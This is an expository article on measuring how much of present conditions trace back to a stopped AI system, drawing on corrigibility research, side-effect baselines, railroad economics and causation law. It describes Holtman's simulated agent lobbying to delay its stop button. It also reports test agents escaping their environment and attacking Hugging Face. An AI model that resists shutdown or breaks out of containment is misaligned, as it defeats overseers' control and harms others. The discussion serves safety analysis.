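# Attributing present conditions to an AI system that has been stopped

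## What tracing present conditions to a stopped AI system means

Attributing present conditions to a stopped AI system means estimating how much of a current state of affairs comes from that system, and judging how far anyone can measure its share. A stopped system is a specific AI model or deployment that its operator has retired, withdrawn or switched off. It produces nothing new, but programs it wrote may still run, documents it drafted may still be in force, and people who worked with it may have kept the habits they formed then.

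Organisations stop AI systems for many reasons. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) examined forty campaigns against algorithms that critics considered harmful, including a chatbot run by a US eating-disorder association. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the forty systems by the time the study appeared. Governments can also force a stop. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not restore full access until July 1 (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*).

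Little of the work on stopping AI systems examines what happens afterward. Johnson and colleagues divide a campaign into six phases and call the last one "death". Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None of the forty fully specifies what an operator must preserve when a system stops. This matters for attribution because a retired system's logs and archives are often the only direct evidence of what it did.

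### How alignment researchers define shutdown

The most exact definitions of stopping come from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as their designers intend. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set the terms. They call an agent corrigible if it meets at least four conditions:

- it tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off;
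- it does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers;
- it tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports the breakage;
- it preserves the programmers' ability to correct or shut it down, including in any new agents that it builds.

For an agent with a shutdown button, they add five requirements on its utility function, the numerical score that the agent maximises. The function must reward shutting down after the button is pressed. It must give the agent no incentive to prevent the press and none to cause it. The agent may build other agents only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, it should pursue its normal goal.

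Both lists cover only one kind of leftover, other running agents, and leave out documents and changed habits. The formal model shows why. The agent acts once, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. In the simplest version, the score for shutting down depends only on whether the last action counts as a shutdown, so the effects of the first action don't change it. Soares and colleagues later let the score depend on the first action too, so that it can reflect the creation of a successor that nobody can shut down.

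The paper also mentions the wider difficulty. Near the end, it describes an agent that has started constructing a building when the shutdown signal arrives. If the agent drops control of its heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it has to take down everything it has started, parts of the agent must stay active for hours or days. The paper leaves the question open.

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) made the definition more precise. In their model, a single variable records whether the system and any subagents have shut down, and a well-behaved system must satisfy three conditions. Obedience means that the system shuts down with probability 1 when asked. Vigilance means that the human requests shutdown whenever letting the system continue has a lower expected value than stopping it. Caution means that the expected value of the world after a shutdown, as the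 human would judge it, is at least zero, the neutral level.

Caution comes closest to addressing the aftermath of a shutdown, since a system would fail it if its past actions left the world bad enough. But it assigns a single overall value to the resulting world and gives no way to tell which parts of that world came from the system. Carey and Everitt remark that at shutdown an agent should ideally "cease its influence on the world" and hand control back to the user, and that the definition of shutdown has had only limited attention. If their ideal is taken literally, almost no system that did useful work could meet it, because even one memo that people still follow is an influence.

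The most recent treatment, Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), is narrower. Thorstad asks for agents that, in specified circumstances, shut down on request and do not try to prevent such requests, and that otherwise pursue their goals competently. He sets aside the 2015 conditions on deception, repair and the preservation of control as beyond his scope. His definition is adequate for his subject, which is whether people could stop a dangerous agent before it caused a catastrophe, but it does not cover what the agent did in the years before anyone asked it to stop.

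*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) simulates an agent that obeys a stop button but still affects what remains afterwards. The agent runs a car factory, and after six time steps the public is due to press a button that tells it to stop building petrol cars. Before then, the agent diverts some of its production capacity to lobbying for a delay. This breaks the rule against preventing the press, so the agent is not corrigible. It does stop building petrol cars when the button is pressed, but the extra ones it built during the delay would remain on the road.

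### What remains after the stop

Johnson and colleagues describe a Medicaid beneficiary in Arkansas who asked the state to turn off an algorithm that had cut home-care hours and to return to the older assessments by people. An operator can turn off an algorithm in a moment, but returning to the older assessments is harder because a system's effects persist through people, code, data and institutions.

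After an AI system is stopped, people keep the expectations and skills they developed around it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), a paper on testing AI systems for failures, warns that an organisation may keep outdated assumptions about what a retired system could do, and that these can lead to safety incidents with its successor. Code that the system wrote can still run. Its classifications may remain in databases, unmarked among entries made by staff, and a later model may learn from them. Institutions keep the forms, thresholds and approval steps they designed around the system.

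Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, offers a typology of these remnants. He defines AI debris as the institutional, social and technical remnants of an AI system that persist after its active use and continue to influence decisions, legitimacy and organisational capability. He distinguishes six domains:

- legitimacy debris, a lasting loss of trust in the institution;
- accountability debris, where nobody owns the job of putting things right;
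- capability debris, the loss of human skill and judgment;
- data debris, wrong or biased records that the system created;
- procedural debris, workflows that still presuppose the system's outputs;
- equity debris, harm to identifiable people that nobody has remedied.

He also explains why such remnants last. Staff keep the system's categories as informal best practice. Its outputs feed back into the records and shape later decisions, and workflows that people adapted to it are hard to reverse. Some staff keep citing its results to avoid blame, and others are too out of practice to work without it.

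The typology is useful as a list of places to look, but the paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how much debris any system left. One of its two cases is Amazon's experimental hiring tool, which scored applicants from one to five stars and learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". Frimpong acknowledges that no independently verified account shows how the tool affected Amazon's later hiring, so any lasting effect is an inference.

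Frimpong's other case, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, is much better documented. The tax administration used a self-learning algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag possible fraud, and a parliamentary inquiry found that the agency had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. That figure covers the whole affair, and Frimpong does not estimate how many families officials would have accused without the algorithm. He leaves to future work an index that would score debris.

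### Three questions inside "traces back"

An invented example makes the problem easier to handle. A public agency has 1,000 written procedures in force. Its staff wrote 600 of them. System A, a language model that the agency has since retired, drafted the other 400, and a complete drafting log shows which ones. Someone remarks that much of how the agency works today traces back to System A. The remark could answer any of three questions:

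- Production: did System A produce this procedure?
- Difference: would the agency's procedures be different if System A had not been there?
- Answerability: who must answer for the procedure, and put it right if it does harm?

The log records that System A drafted 400 of the 1,000 procedures, so its origin share, the fraction of present items that it produced, is 40%. This figure stays the same whether or not the staff would have written equivalent procedures themselves. Real cases often lack such a log, so investigators depend on file metadata or on watermarks, which are statistical patterns placed in generated text.

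The log doesn't show whether the agency has more procedures today because of System A, since it would be the same whether or not the staff would have written them anyway. If the staff had been about to write procedures on the same 400 subjects when System A arrived, the agency might have 1,000 procedures today even without System A. If they had neither the time nor the intention, the agency might have 600.

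Scientists who study air pollution make a similar distinction. *Source apportionment and sensitivity analysis* (Clappier, Belis and colleagues, 2017) defines a source's contribution as the part of a pollutant's concentration that comes from that source, and its impact as the change in concentration that follows from a change in its emissions. The two are equivalent when concentration responds linearly to emissions. When the response is nonlinear, a regulator cannot use a table of contributions to work out what a reduction would achieve. An agency whose staff would have filled the gap left by System A is in the nonlinear case, so the system's origin share is a poor guide to the difference it made.

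Clappier and colleagues caution that impacts hold only for the exact reduction that the modeller simulated. The same limit applies to System A. Halving the estimated effect of its complete absence does not show what would have happened if it had drafted half as much.

Answerability is separate from the other two. The official who approved a faulty procedure may have to answer for it even though System A drafted it and the staff would have written the same thing. Investigators can also establish production long before anyone settles responsibility. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face stopped the attack while its origin was still unknown, and four days passed before OpenAI established that its own agents were behind it. Tracing the attack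 to those agents established production, but who owed what to whom was a separate issue for lawyers and officials.

Frimpong's typology mixes production, difference and answerability, which is reasonable for an auditor's checklist. For data debris, he checks whether current records still contain classifications that the withdrawn system produced, which is a question about production. For accountability debris, he checks whether the institution can name a party responsible for remediation. For capability debris, he checks whether staff could competently perform the task as it was before the AI arrived. This is closer to a question about difference, but it compares the present with the past, and skills might have changed since then even without AI. Measuring what fraction of present conditions is attributable to the system requires answers about production and difference. Answerability also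 depends on law and ethics, so a percentage can't settle it.

### Potential outcomes and the but-for test

Statisticians define the effect of System A as the difference between two potential outcomes, the number of procedures the agency has today after using the system and the number it would have today if it had not. Only the first can be observed, because the agency did use System A. In a drug trial, researchers deal with this problem by giving the drug to some patients at random and comparing group averages. There is no second copy of the agency to serve as a control group, so the second number has to be estimated.

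Lawyers use a related idea, the but-for test, for single events. Something counts as a cause of an outcome only if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Under this test, System A counts as a cause of a procedure only if the procedure would not exist without System A. The test gives the wrong answer in some situations, notably where two causes were each enough on their own, but it is the usual starting point.

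For a quantity such as a count, the same comparison gives a fraction. Let Y actual be the present value of the outcome, and Y comparison its value in the comparison world, the specified alternative history in which the stopped system was absent. Then:

**counterfactual share = (Y actual − Y comparison) / Y actual**

If the staff would have written none of the 400 procedures and everything else would have stayed the same, Y comparison is 600 and the counterfactual share is (1,000 − 600) / 1,000, or 40%, equal to the origin share. If they would instead have written one procedure on each of the same 400 subjects, Y comparison is 1,000 and the counterfactual share is zero.

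The result can also fall outside this range. If System A's drafts prompted the staff to write further procedures that they would otherwise have skipped, Y comparison drops below 600 and the counterfactual share exceeds 40%. If System A slowed the staff down so much that the agency would have more than 1,000 procedures without it, the share is negative. The formula suits outcomes that the system increased. If the system reduced something, such as a backlog of complaints, dividing by a small remaining backlog produces a large negative percentage that few readers would interpret correctly. The plain difference is easier to understand in such cases.

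### What a share claim has to specify

A statement such as "System A accounts for 40% of the agency's procedures" has no definite meaning until the speaker has specified the outcome variable, the system, the comparison world and the date.

The outcome variable is the measurable present condition that someone wants to trace. Small changes in how it is defined can change the answer considerably. If System A drafted 40% of the procedures and its drafts are on average twice as long as those of the staff, its share can correctly be given as either 40% of the procedures or about 57% of the words.

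It can be unclear what counts as the system, and the choice changes the share of present conditions attributed to it. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, as Perez explains. Fable 5, the public release, ran behind classifiers that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers with some safeguards lifted. A share for the model would include the work of both groups of users, while a share for the public deployment would exclude the work of Mythos 5 users. The choice also affects substitution, in which another system or person would have done the stopped system's work in its absence. If only the latest version of System A had been absent, the agency might have drafted the same procedures with the previous version, but that substitute would also be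 gone if the whole family of models had been absent.

The comparison world defines what was there in the system's place. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, use what they consider the most natural baseline, a world in which nobody ever succeeded in turning the AI on. Other baselines can give very different shares. All of these comparisons are easy to confuse with the one an agency makes when it plans to retire a system. Under *Statement 40*, part of the Australian government's standard for AI, agencies are to analyse the impact of decommissioning a system so that they can find dependencies and keep services running. That analysis covers only what happens after the switch-off. For System A, it might show that little would change, since the 400 procedures remain in force without it, even though the counterfactual share could be 40%.

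The date matters because staff continue to repeal old procedures and write new ones after System A has stopped, which changes both numbers in the formula. A share without a date could refer to the day of retirement or to any day since.

### Why the outcome has to be coarse

Describing the present in as much detail as possible makes it useless to ask what would be different without System A. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that everything anyone does, or fails to do, has some effect on the future, because particles end up in different places and the differences compound with time. In a complete description of the world, almost everything would differ without System A, including things no one would think of blaming on it.

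Holtman's model contains an extreme version of this point, because he stipulates that every state of the world includes a complete record of the states that led to it. Two histories that have once differed can then never reach the same state again, even if they become alike in every respect people care about. Under this description, the whole of the present would be attributable to any stopped system, even one that ran for a minute.

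Armstrong and Levinstein propose coarse-graining as the remedy. They choose a set of variables and treat two worlds as equivalent if all those variables have the same values in both. Let X stand for the AI having been turned on. An exact world *w* either contains the active AI or does not, so its probability is zero either given X or given not-X, and comparing the two probabilities is useless. Once the worlds are grouped by the vector of those variables' values, V(*w*), it makes sense to ask how close P(V(*w*) | X) is to P(V(*w*) | not-X).

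"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" proposes restraining a running AI by penalising it for large effects, so it calls for millions or even billions of variables describing the world, from the air pressure in Dhaka to closing prices in Shanghai. Attributing one present condition to a stopped AI requires only the variable that describes that condition.

Variables tied too directly to the AI itself, such as its own electricity consumption, are excluded. A similar rule applies to shares. If the outcome is "procedures that System A drafted", the counterfactual share is 100% by definition, since no such procedure could exist without System A.

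Chaotic processes raise a further difficulty that coarse-graining alone does not remove. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. This changes a coarse variable, the winner of the election. They would still not call this a high impact, because many trivial events could have swung so close a vote. They look instead at changes that someone could have predicted in advance. For a share, the corresponding step is to make the comparison Y an average over the plausible histories without the system, weighted by probability, so that a single lucky or unlucky history does not decide the result.

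If the staff would have covered the same 400 subjects in their own words, System A's measured effect depends on how finely the outcome is defined. If the outcome is the exact wording of the procedures, none of System A's 400 texts would exist without it, so at least 40% of the present texts would be missing. That figure could approach 100% if each of the staff's own 600 procedures borrowed even a phrase from System A's drafts. The number of procedures in force, however, would be unchanged. If the outcome is whether the agency has any written procedures, the answer is yes with or without System A, so this outcome is too coarse to show any effect. The number of procedures in force ignores differences of phrasing but still reflects a missing procedure, and the agency can count it.

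## Choosing the world to compare with

An agency that wants to say how many of its procedures are due to a retired system has to specify what it would have had instead. It could compare today with the day before the system arrived, with a world that has no AI of that kind, or with one in which it bought a rival's product. Each comparison gives a different share, and for the agency with 1,000 procedures the shares differ widely.

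Here the outcome variable is the number of today's 1,000 procedures that the comparison world lacks. That world lacks a procedure if it has none on the same subject or has one that requires something different. A difference in wording alone does not count as a lack. Dividing the number by 1,000 gives the share.

| Comparison world | What it holds fixed | Question it answers | Procedures that differ | Share |
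|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency on the day before System A arrived | Everything, as it stood then | How much has changed since? | 550 | 55% |
| No comparable AI anywhere | Staff, budget and new laws | How much depends on this kind of technology? | 250 | 25% |
| System A never deployed, rivals fill the gap | The rest of the AI market | How much depends on this system in particular? | 60 | 6% |
| System A stopped a year earlier | Everything up to that date | What did the last year of use add? | 15 | 1.5% |
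| System A idle for a single step | Everything up to that step | What did this one action add? | One figure per action | – |

Of the 550 changed procedures, System A drafted 400. Staff wrote or rewrote the other 150 themselves in the same years, some because of a new law. A before-and-after comparison attributes all 550 to System A. That figure is easy to check against the archived rulebook, but it measures System A's effect only if the agency would have changed no procedures without it.

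If no comparable AI had been available, staff would still have responded to the new law and written their own versions of many procedures that System A drafted, so 250 requirements would differ. If rival models had been on the market, the agency would have bought one, and it would have produced the same requirements on most of the same subjects, so only 60 would differ. If those 60 are all among the 250, the other 190 depend on the agency having had some AI, but not on that AI being System A. The comparison with an earlier stop keeps everything System A did until a year before its retirement and assumes that another model took over from then on.

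All four percentages are correct. A critic who says 55% and a vendor who says 6% may agree on every fact in the case. The origin share stays at 40% throughout.

### Baselines for agents that are still running

Researchers who study AI side effects have argued about these choices in most detail, though for another purpose. They want to penalise an agent for changing the world more than its task requires, and to do so they need a baseline from which to measure change. Armstrong and Levinstein, who use the world in which nobody ever turned the AI on, also describe how such a world could come about. The switch-on signal passes through a wire in an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting it. The world without the AI then has a probability above zero and needs no other departure from the actual one. One penalty they propose is the largest gap between the two sets of probabilities,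 where V stands for the values of the coarse variables, X for the AI having been turned on and R for the penalty:

**R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | not-X)|**

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three baselines in small simulated grid worlds:

- the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began;
- inaction, the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start;
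- stepwise inaction, the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action.

In one grid world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal square. Under the starting-state baseline, two of the three measures of deviation led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, because the person's meal would have counted as a change. Under both inaction baselines, the agent left the sushi alone. In another grid world, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the inaction world, so under most versions of the penalty for deviating from that world, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The paper calls this offsetting. The stepwise baseline avoided both faults, since it penalises each action only once, when the agent takes it.

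Largely the same team later found a fault in the stepwise baseline. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise penalty applies when the agent opens the door. After that, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to close the door. The paper recommends a baseline that runs from the beginning, which does give the agent a reason to close it.

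Closing the door is also a form of offsetting, and a desirable one. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that existing baselines either allow all offsetting or remove all of it, and conclude that a new one is needed. They also want the baseline to represent safe behaviour. If the baseline for a car on a highway is doing nothing, the car crashes, and an agent compared with that crash can do a good deal of damage without penalty. In the 2020 paper, by contrast, the baseline is meant to represent what happens by default, whether good or bad, so that the agent is not held responsible for outcomes it did not cause.

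*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) still compares with a world in which the agent is never deployed. It sets the line between benefit and detriment at the value people would obtain in that world. The model starts from the state of the world when the agent becomes available and lets human activity continue. A single table of probabilities covers everything that happens without the agent, so whoever fills in the table decides whether a rival agent appears.

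### What carries over to a system that has stopped

A penalty is meant to change what an agent does next. A stopped system takes no further actions, so no choice of baseline can give it a reason to snatch sushi or put vases back. But the error behind the sushi case can still occur. The starting-state baseline penalizes the agent for someone else's meal, and a before-and-after comparison similarly counts procedures that staff wrote because of a new law as effects of System A.

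The door problem mostly disappears in hindsight, provided that the investigator counts gains as well as losses. Suppose that System A's working life consisted of *n* steps. Let F(t) be the number of today's procedures that the agency would still have if System A had stopped acting after *t* steps and a rival's model had taken over. The effect of the next step is then F(t + 1) − F(t). When the investigator adds up all the steps, everything cancels except the two ends:

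**[F(1) − F(0)] + [F(2) − F(1)] + … + [F(n) − F(n − 1)] = F(n) − F(0)**

F(n) is 1,000, the actual number. F(0) is about 940, the number that would survive if the rival had done the work from the start. The stepwise effects therefore add up to 60 procedures, the same as the comparison with a rival, as long as every step's comparison runs forward to today. In the door example, opening the door loses a vase and closing it saves one, so the total is zero. The shopping agent had no reason to close the door because saving the vase would not have lowered its penalty.

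The figure for an earlier stop is part of the same sum. If F is 985 one year before the end, the last year's steps account for 15 of the 60 procedures and the earlier years' steps for the other 45.

Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, uses a similar cancellation in a scheme for insuring AI agents action by action. Within one insured category, the total charge depends only on the exposure at the start and at the end, so an operator cannot lower the bill by splitting one large action into ten small ones. Chen's formula also specifies what the agent does after the action, which a stepwise comparison needs in order to have a definite value. For example, if System A had skipped a draft on Monday but written it on Tuesday, the skipped step would have made no difference.

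Being idle also differs from never having been deployed. Lindner and colleagues note that an agent can influence its surroundings just by being present, and the difference can be large for a system that people depend on. If a system that dispatches a city's ambulances had sat idle, nobody would have answered the calls, so a comparison with idleness would attribute every ambulance that arrived to the system. But if the city had never deployed it, human dispatchers would have kept their jobs and sent most of the same ambulances. Idleness is a convenient baseline for a penalty because an agent can always choose to do nothing. It is less suitable for calculating the system's share of present conditions, because it usually describes a breakdown that the city would not have tolerated.

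### People who reacted to the system

An investigator who removes System A from the record also has to consider how everyone else would have acted without it. Some of the agency's procedures are instructions for checking System A's drafts. A rival developer may have released its model early because System A was selling well. Without System A, that model might have come out a year later, and the agency would have worked by hand until then. The number of procedures that differ would then be between 60, if the rival model were available at once, and 250, if no rival model ever came out.

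Armstrong and Levinstein faced a similar problem. News that an AI had done something, however modest, might spread and affect economic policy or the later development of AI. They suggest keeping the AI in a sealed box so that nobody outside can see whether it is on. Any difference between the two worlds then comes from its decisions rather than its existence. Nobody boxed System A, so anyone estimating its share has to include people's reactions to its existence or state that the estimate excludes them.

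They also remark that if the signal failed to get through the wire, the designers would probably just try again. A comparison world for a retired system has the same weakness. If System A's installation had failed one morning, the agency would have called the vendor and had it running by the afternoon. The comparison therefore needs a lasting cause for the system's absence, and different causes produce different worlds. "System A was never deployed" could mean that the agency awarded the contract to another bidder, in which case System A would still have existed elsewhere and its rivals would have behaved much as they did. It could also mean that the developer never built System A, in which case the whole market might have moved differently.

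When an agent has yet to act, the modeller does not need to change the past. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, distinguish causal reasoning, which concerns future events, from counterfactual reasoning, which concerns past events. Only counterfactual reasoning requires the modeller to change a past event and trace the consequences. The easiest change to defend is a small one at a moment when things could have gone either way, such as a close decision between two bidders.

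### Small differences that grow

Comparing two histories by their procedures instead of their particles hides most of the small differences between them, but not all. Lindner and colleagues observe that chaotic processes such as the weather can affect coarse features too. For example, an agency could end up with a different rule on remote work because a storm closed its office in one history but not in the other.

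Chance therefore produces differences even between two histories that both contain System A. Suppose the same years could be rerun with System A in place, and 30 of today's 1,000 procedures did not reappear because a different official chaired a meeting or a complaint never arrived. Now suppose a typical history without System A lacks 90 of them. System A's effect is then about 60 procedures, since about 30 would have been missing anyway. An investigator who compares the actual present with one imagined alternative and counts every mismatch will overstate the effect of any system, including one that did nothing.

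Comparing probabilities avoids this. If a rule on storing visitor records had a 90% chance of existing today given System A and a 40% chance given a rival's model, System A's expected contribution to that rule is the difference, 0.5. Adding up these differences over all 1,000 procedures gives the expected number that differ. A total of 60 could come from 60 procedures that were certain with System A and impossible without it, or from 120 procedures that System A made 50 percentage points more likely. In the second case, nobody can list the 60 procedures that exist because of System A, although the share is still 6%.

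### American railroads in 1890

Economic historians had a similar dispute sixty years ago. Most of them took it for granted that railroads had driven the growth of the United States in the nineteenth century. Robert Fogel, in a book of 1964, asked what the economy of 1890 would have lost without them. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, sets out the method, which prices the cost of moving the same goods between the same places by other means:

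**social saving = (price without railroads − price with railroads) × quantity shipped with railroads**

Fogel's estimate of how much railroads saved the American economy depended on the alternative he compared them with. In his first calculation, published in 1962, the saving exceeded a third of national income if wagons were the only alternative. With canals as the alternative, the saving on farm goods shipped between regions was about 1% of national income.

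Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, summarise Fogel's figures. Railroads saved at most 0.6% of gross national product (GNP) on farm shipments between regions and 2.1% on hauls from farms to local markets, or 2.7% together. For all freight, but not passengers, Fogel put the ceiling at 4.7%. Lance Davis, in a review essay on Fogel's book, takes its conclusion to mean that without railroads, Americans would have reached their January 1, 1890 income per head by March 31 that year.

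Fogel separated how much people used railroads from how much difference they made. If railroads had been only a fraction cheaper than canals and equally good, they would have taken over the traffic but been worth little to society. According to Leunig, the historian Albert Fishlow found that the trunk lines carried a large part of the traffic but accounted for only 8% of the total saving, because they tended to follow routes that already had good canals. For the same reason, System A can have a 40% origin share and a 6% counterfactual share.

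Fogel also worked out the substitute in detail. He proposed 37 canals, some 5,000 miles in all, that would have covered their costs in a country without railroads, and studied the terrain to find their routes and gradients. It is much easier to just assert that a substitute would have appeared, as Friedrich Engels did when he argued that someone else would have filled Napoleon's place because such a man has always appeared when he became necessary. A chapter in *Arguing about justice* dismisses this as meaningless teleology. Anyone who claims that a rival would have replaced System A should be able to name the rival and show that its model was on sale at the time and that the agency could have afforded it.

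Researchers can also test evidence of this kind. Fogel thought his proposed canals would offset 30% of the loss on local hauls. Donaldson and Hornbeck calculated how cheaply each county could reach its markets with and without railroads, and found that the canals would have offset only 13% of the total loss to agriculture. Their estimate of that total loss, 3.4% of GNP, is still fairly close to Fogel's 2.7%.

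The main objection is that Fogel kept the rest of the economy as it was. In 1969 Paul David argued that cheap transport let other industries grow and so lower their own costs, and suggested that the benefits could be ten times the social saving. Leunig accepts the principle but notes that David didn't name any such industries or estimate the effect. Hornbeck and Rotemberg have since supplied estimates for manufacturing in *Growth Off the Rails* (2024). Factories in most counties used less labour, material and capital than was efficient, so when railroads encouraged them to expand, output rose by more than costs. They estimate that without railroads, national productivity in 1890 would have been 5.5% lower with the US population held fixed, on top of Fogel's 2.7%. If workers' wellbeing is held fixed instead, fewer immigrants come, the population is smaller and the loss is 27%.

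Fogel's figure and Hornbeck and Rotemberg's both describe a United States without railroads, but they differ by a factor of five. Fogel presented his as an upper limit, and Hornbeck and Rotemberg show that the loss can exceed it if other activities would have shrunk too. The count of 60 procedures in System A's case rests on a similar assumption, that the agency would have had the same duties and staff. If the government had given the agency a new area to regulate because System A drafted quickly, and would not have done so with a rival's slower model, every procedure in that area would belong in the count.

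Fogel's comparison world also lacks a history. nLab's *Linear logic, Mozilla Rust?*, a page on a mathematics wiki, reproduces an objection by Weinryb, who draws on the philosopher Jon Elster. Weinryb argues that Fogel should have looked for a branching point around 1830 and followed the country forward from there, instead of removing the railroads from 1890. He concedes that this would be a huge task. The task is smaller for a system that an agency used for a few years, because the branching point is recent and some of the people who made the decision can still say what else they were considering.

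### Whether the choice is arbitrary

The share can come out at 55%, 25%, 6% or 1.5% depending on which world is used for comparison, so a sceptic can object that it measures only that choice. The usual reply is that the purpose of the estimate determines which world to use. Leunig defends Fogel in this way. Fogel wanted to show that railroads were not indispensable, and a deliberately generous estimate that still came out small was enough for that. Leunig thinks another method would have been better for measuring how much railroads were worth to their users.

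To check whether System A's influence has ended, the right comparison is a world in which rivals fill the gap. If the comparison were a world with no comparable AI, the share could stay high for as long as the agency used any model, even if System A had no lasting effect. Armstrong and Levinstein offer a suitable test. They imagine a nineteenth-century Londoner of whom no record remains. If someone with all of today's evidence cannot tell whether that person existed, the person's impact was very low. In their formal version, an ideal judge receives a growing random sample of the evidence until the judge finds one answer about ten times better supported than the other. The larger the sample the judge needs, the smaller the impact. For System A, the judge would have to work from what the procedures require, without the drafting log, which would reveal the answer at once.

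Liability depends on what somebody did wrong. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) describes a counterfactual account of harm, in which a decision harms a person if she would have been better off without it. The decision in dispute therefore determines the comparison world. If the complaint is that the agency kept System A running for a year after learning of a serious fault, the relevant world is one in which the agency stopped it earlier, and at most 15 procedures are at issue. If the complaint is that the agency should never have deployed System A, the relevant world is one in which it was never deployed. Whether the agency may then argue in its defence that a rival's model would have made the same mistakes is harder to settle, because either system alone would have been enough to cause the harm.

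The disputed choice between a safe baseline and a default one can depend on the purpose of the comparison. Someone checking for remaining influence needs to know what would have happened by default. A court may need to know what would have happened if the operator had behaved properly, which is closer to what Lindner and colleagues ask of a baseline.

These comparisons give less direct guidance for repair than for any other purpose. Restoring the old rulebook would undo the 150 changes that staff made themselves, including those the new law requires. This would repeat the sushi error, but with people making it. Restoring the world in which a rival filled the gap would mean replacing 60 procedures with whatever another company's model might have written, which nobody wants. Naiff and Goel warn that undoing changes from long ago can do severe harm, since other people may have made decisions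 that rely on them. A repair plan has to compare the future in which a procedure stays with the future in which the agency replaces it. The agency could reasonably start by reading the 250 procedures that depend on some AI having been there, because staff working alone would not have arrived at them.

The reply from purpose therefore works only up to a point. It rules out most of the table for any given question, and it explains why the critic and the vendor can both be right. But it doesn't determine whether to use Hornbeck and Rotemberg's 5.5% or their 27%, which are answers to the same question with different things held fixed. An interested party could also still calculate several shares and publish the most flattering one.

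Chen deals with that last problem by contract. For each kind of action, the insurer and the operator agree beforehand on a cautious alternative to compare it with, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email, or preparing a payment for approval instead of making it. The operator cannot change the alternative after seeing the charge. Chen claims only that the resulting figure is definite once the parties have fixed the terms, not that it is the only valid one. An agency could do the same by writing the comparison world into its plan for retiring a system, before anyone counts procedures. If the agency cannot tell from the evidence which of two versions of that world is right, it can report a share for each, as Hornbeck and Rotemberg did.

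## Causes that would each have been enough

Even when everyone agrees on the comparison world, the but-for test can give an answer that few people would accept. Suppose a standards committee's rule requires hospitals to keep a paper copy of every patient's drug list. Two AI systems that no longer run, System A and System B, both recommended the rule, and the committee would have adopted it on either recommendation alone. If only one of the systems had been absent, the rule would still exist because of the other's recommendation. Each system therefore has a counterfactual share of zero, even though there would be no rule if neither had recommended it.

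This is overdetermination, in which two or more causes are present and each would have been enough to produce the outcome. This case is symmetric because the two recommendations played the same part. In a different version, the committee read System A's draft of the rule first, adopted it and left System B's draft in a folder. If System A had sent nothing, the committee would have adopted the same rule from System B's draft. Philosophers call this preemption, in which one cause produces the outcome and so keeps a backup from producing it. System A again fails the but-for test, even though the committee adopted System A's text.

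Preemption is also common when the comparison world contains a rival. If the 60 procedures that the agency would lack with a rival's model are all among the 400 that System A drafted, then System A produced the other 340, but the agency would have had them anyway. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) discusses a standard example with this structure. A trainee assassin shoots the victim while a supervisor watches, ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The supervisor never fires, just as the rival never drafted anything, but the victim's death does not depend on the trainee's shot because the supervisor would have fired instead.

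### A necessary part of a sufficient set

The best-known repair in law is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré described the idea, and the legal scholar Richard Wright worked it out in detail. An investigator applies it in three steps:

1. List conditions that actually held.
2. Choose a set of them that was enough to produce the outcome.
3. Remove the candidate from the set. If the remaining conditions are no longer enough, the candidate was a cause.

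In *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, Wright (2001) separates the factual question of whether something contributed to a harm from the question of how far anyone is legally responsible for it. The NESS test addresses only the factual question. In *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, Wright (2021) reports that academics generally accept the NESS analysis and that courts increasingly do once they learn of it, though he is its leading advocate.

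The test works well for the two recommendations. Given how the committee operates, System A's recommendation was enough for the rule whatever System B did. Removing that recommendation leaves an empty set, which guarantees nothing, so System A was a cause. By the same steps, System B was also a cause. Beckers, in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, applies this reasoning to two snipers whose bullets pierce a victim's heart at the same moment. Both snipers caused the death, even though neither could have prevented it.

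What Wright calls weak necessity requires only that a cause be necessary within one set of conditions sufficient for the outcome, however many other sufficient sets there are. The but-for test requires strong necessity, meaning the outcome could not have occurred without the cause.

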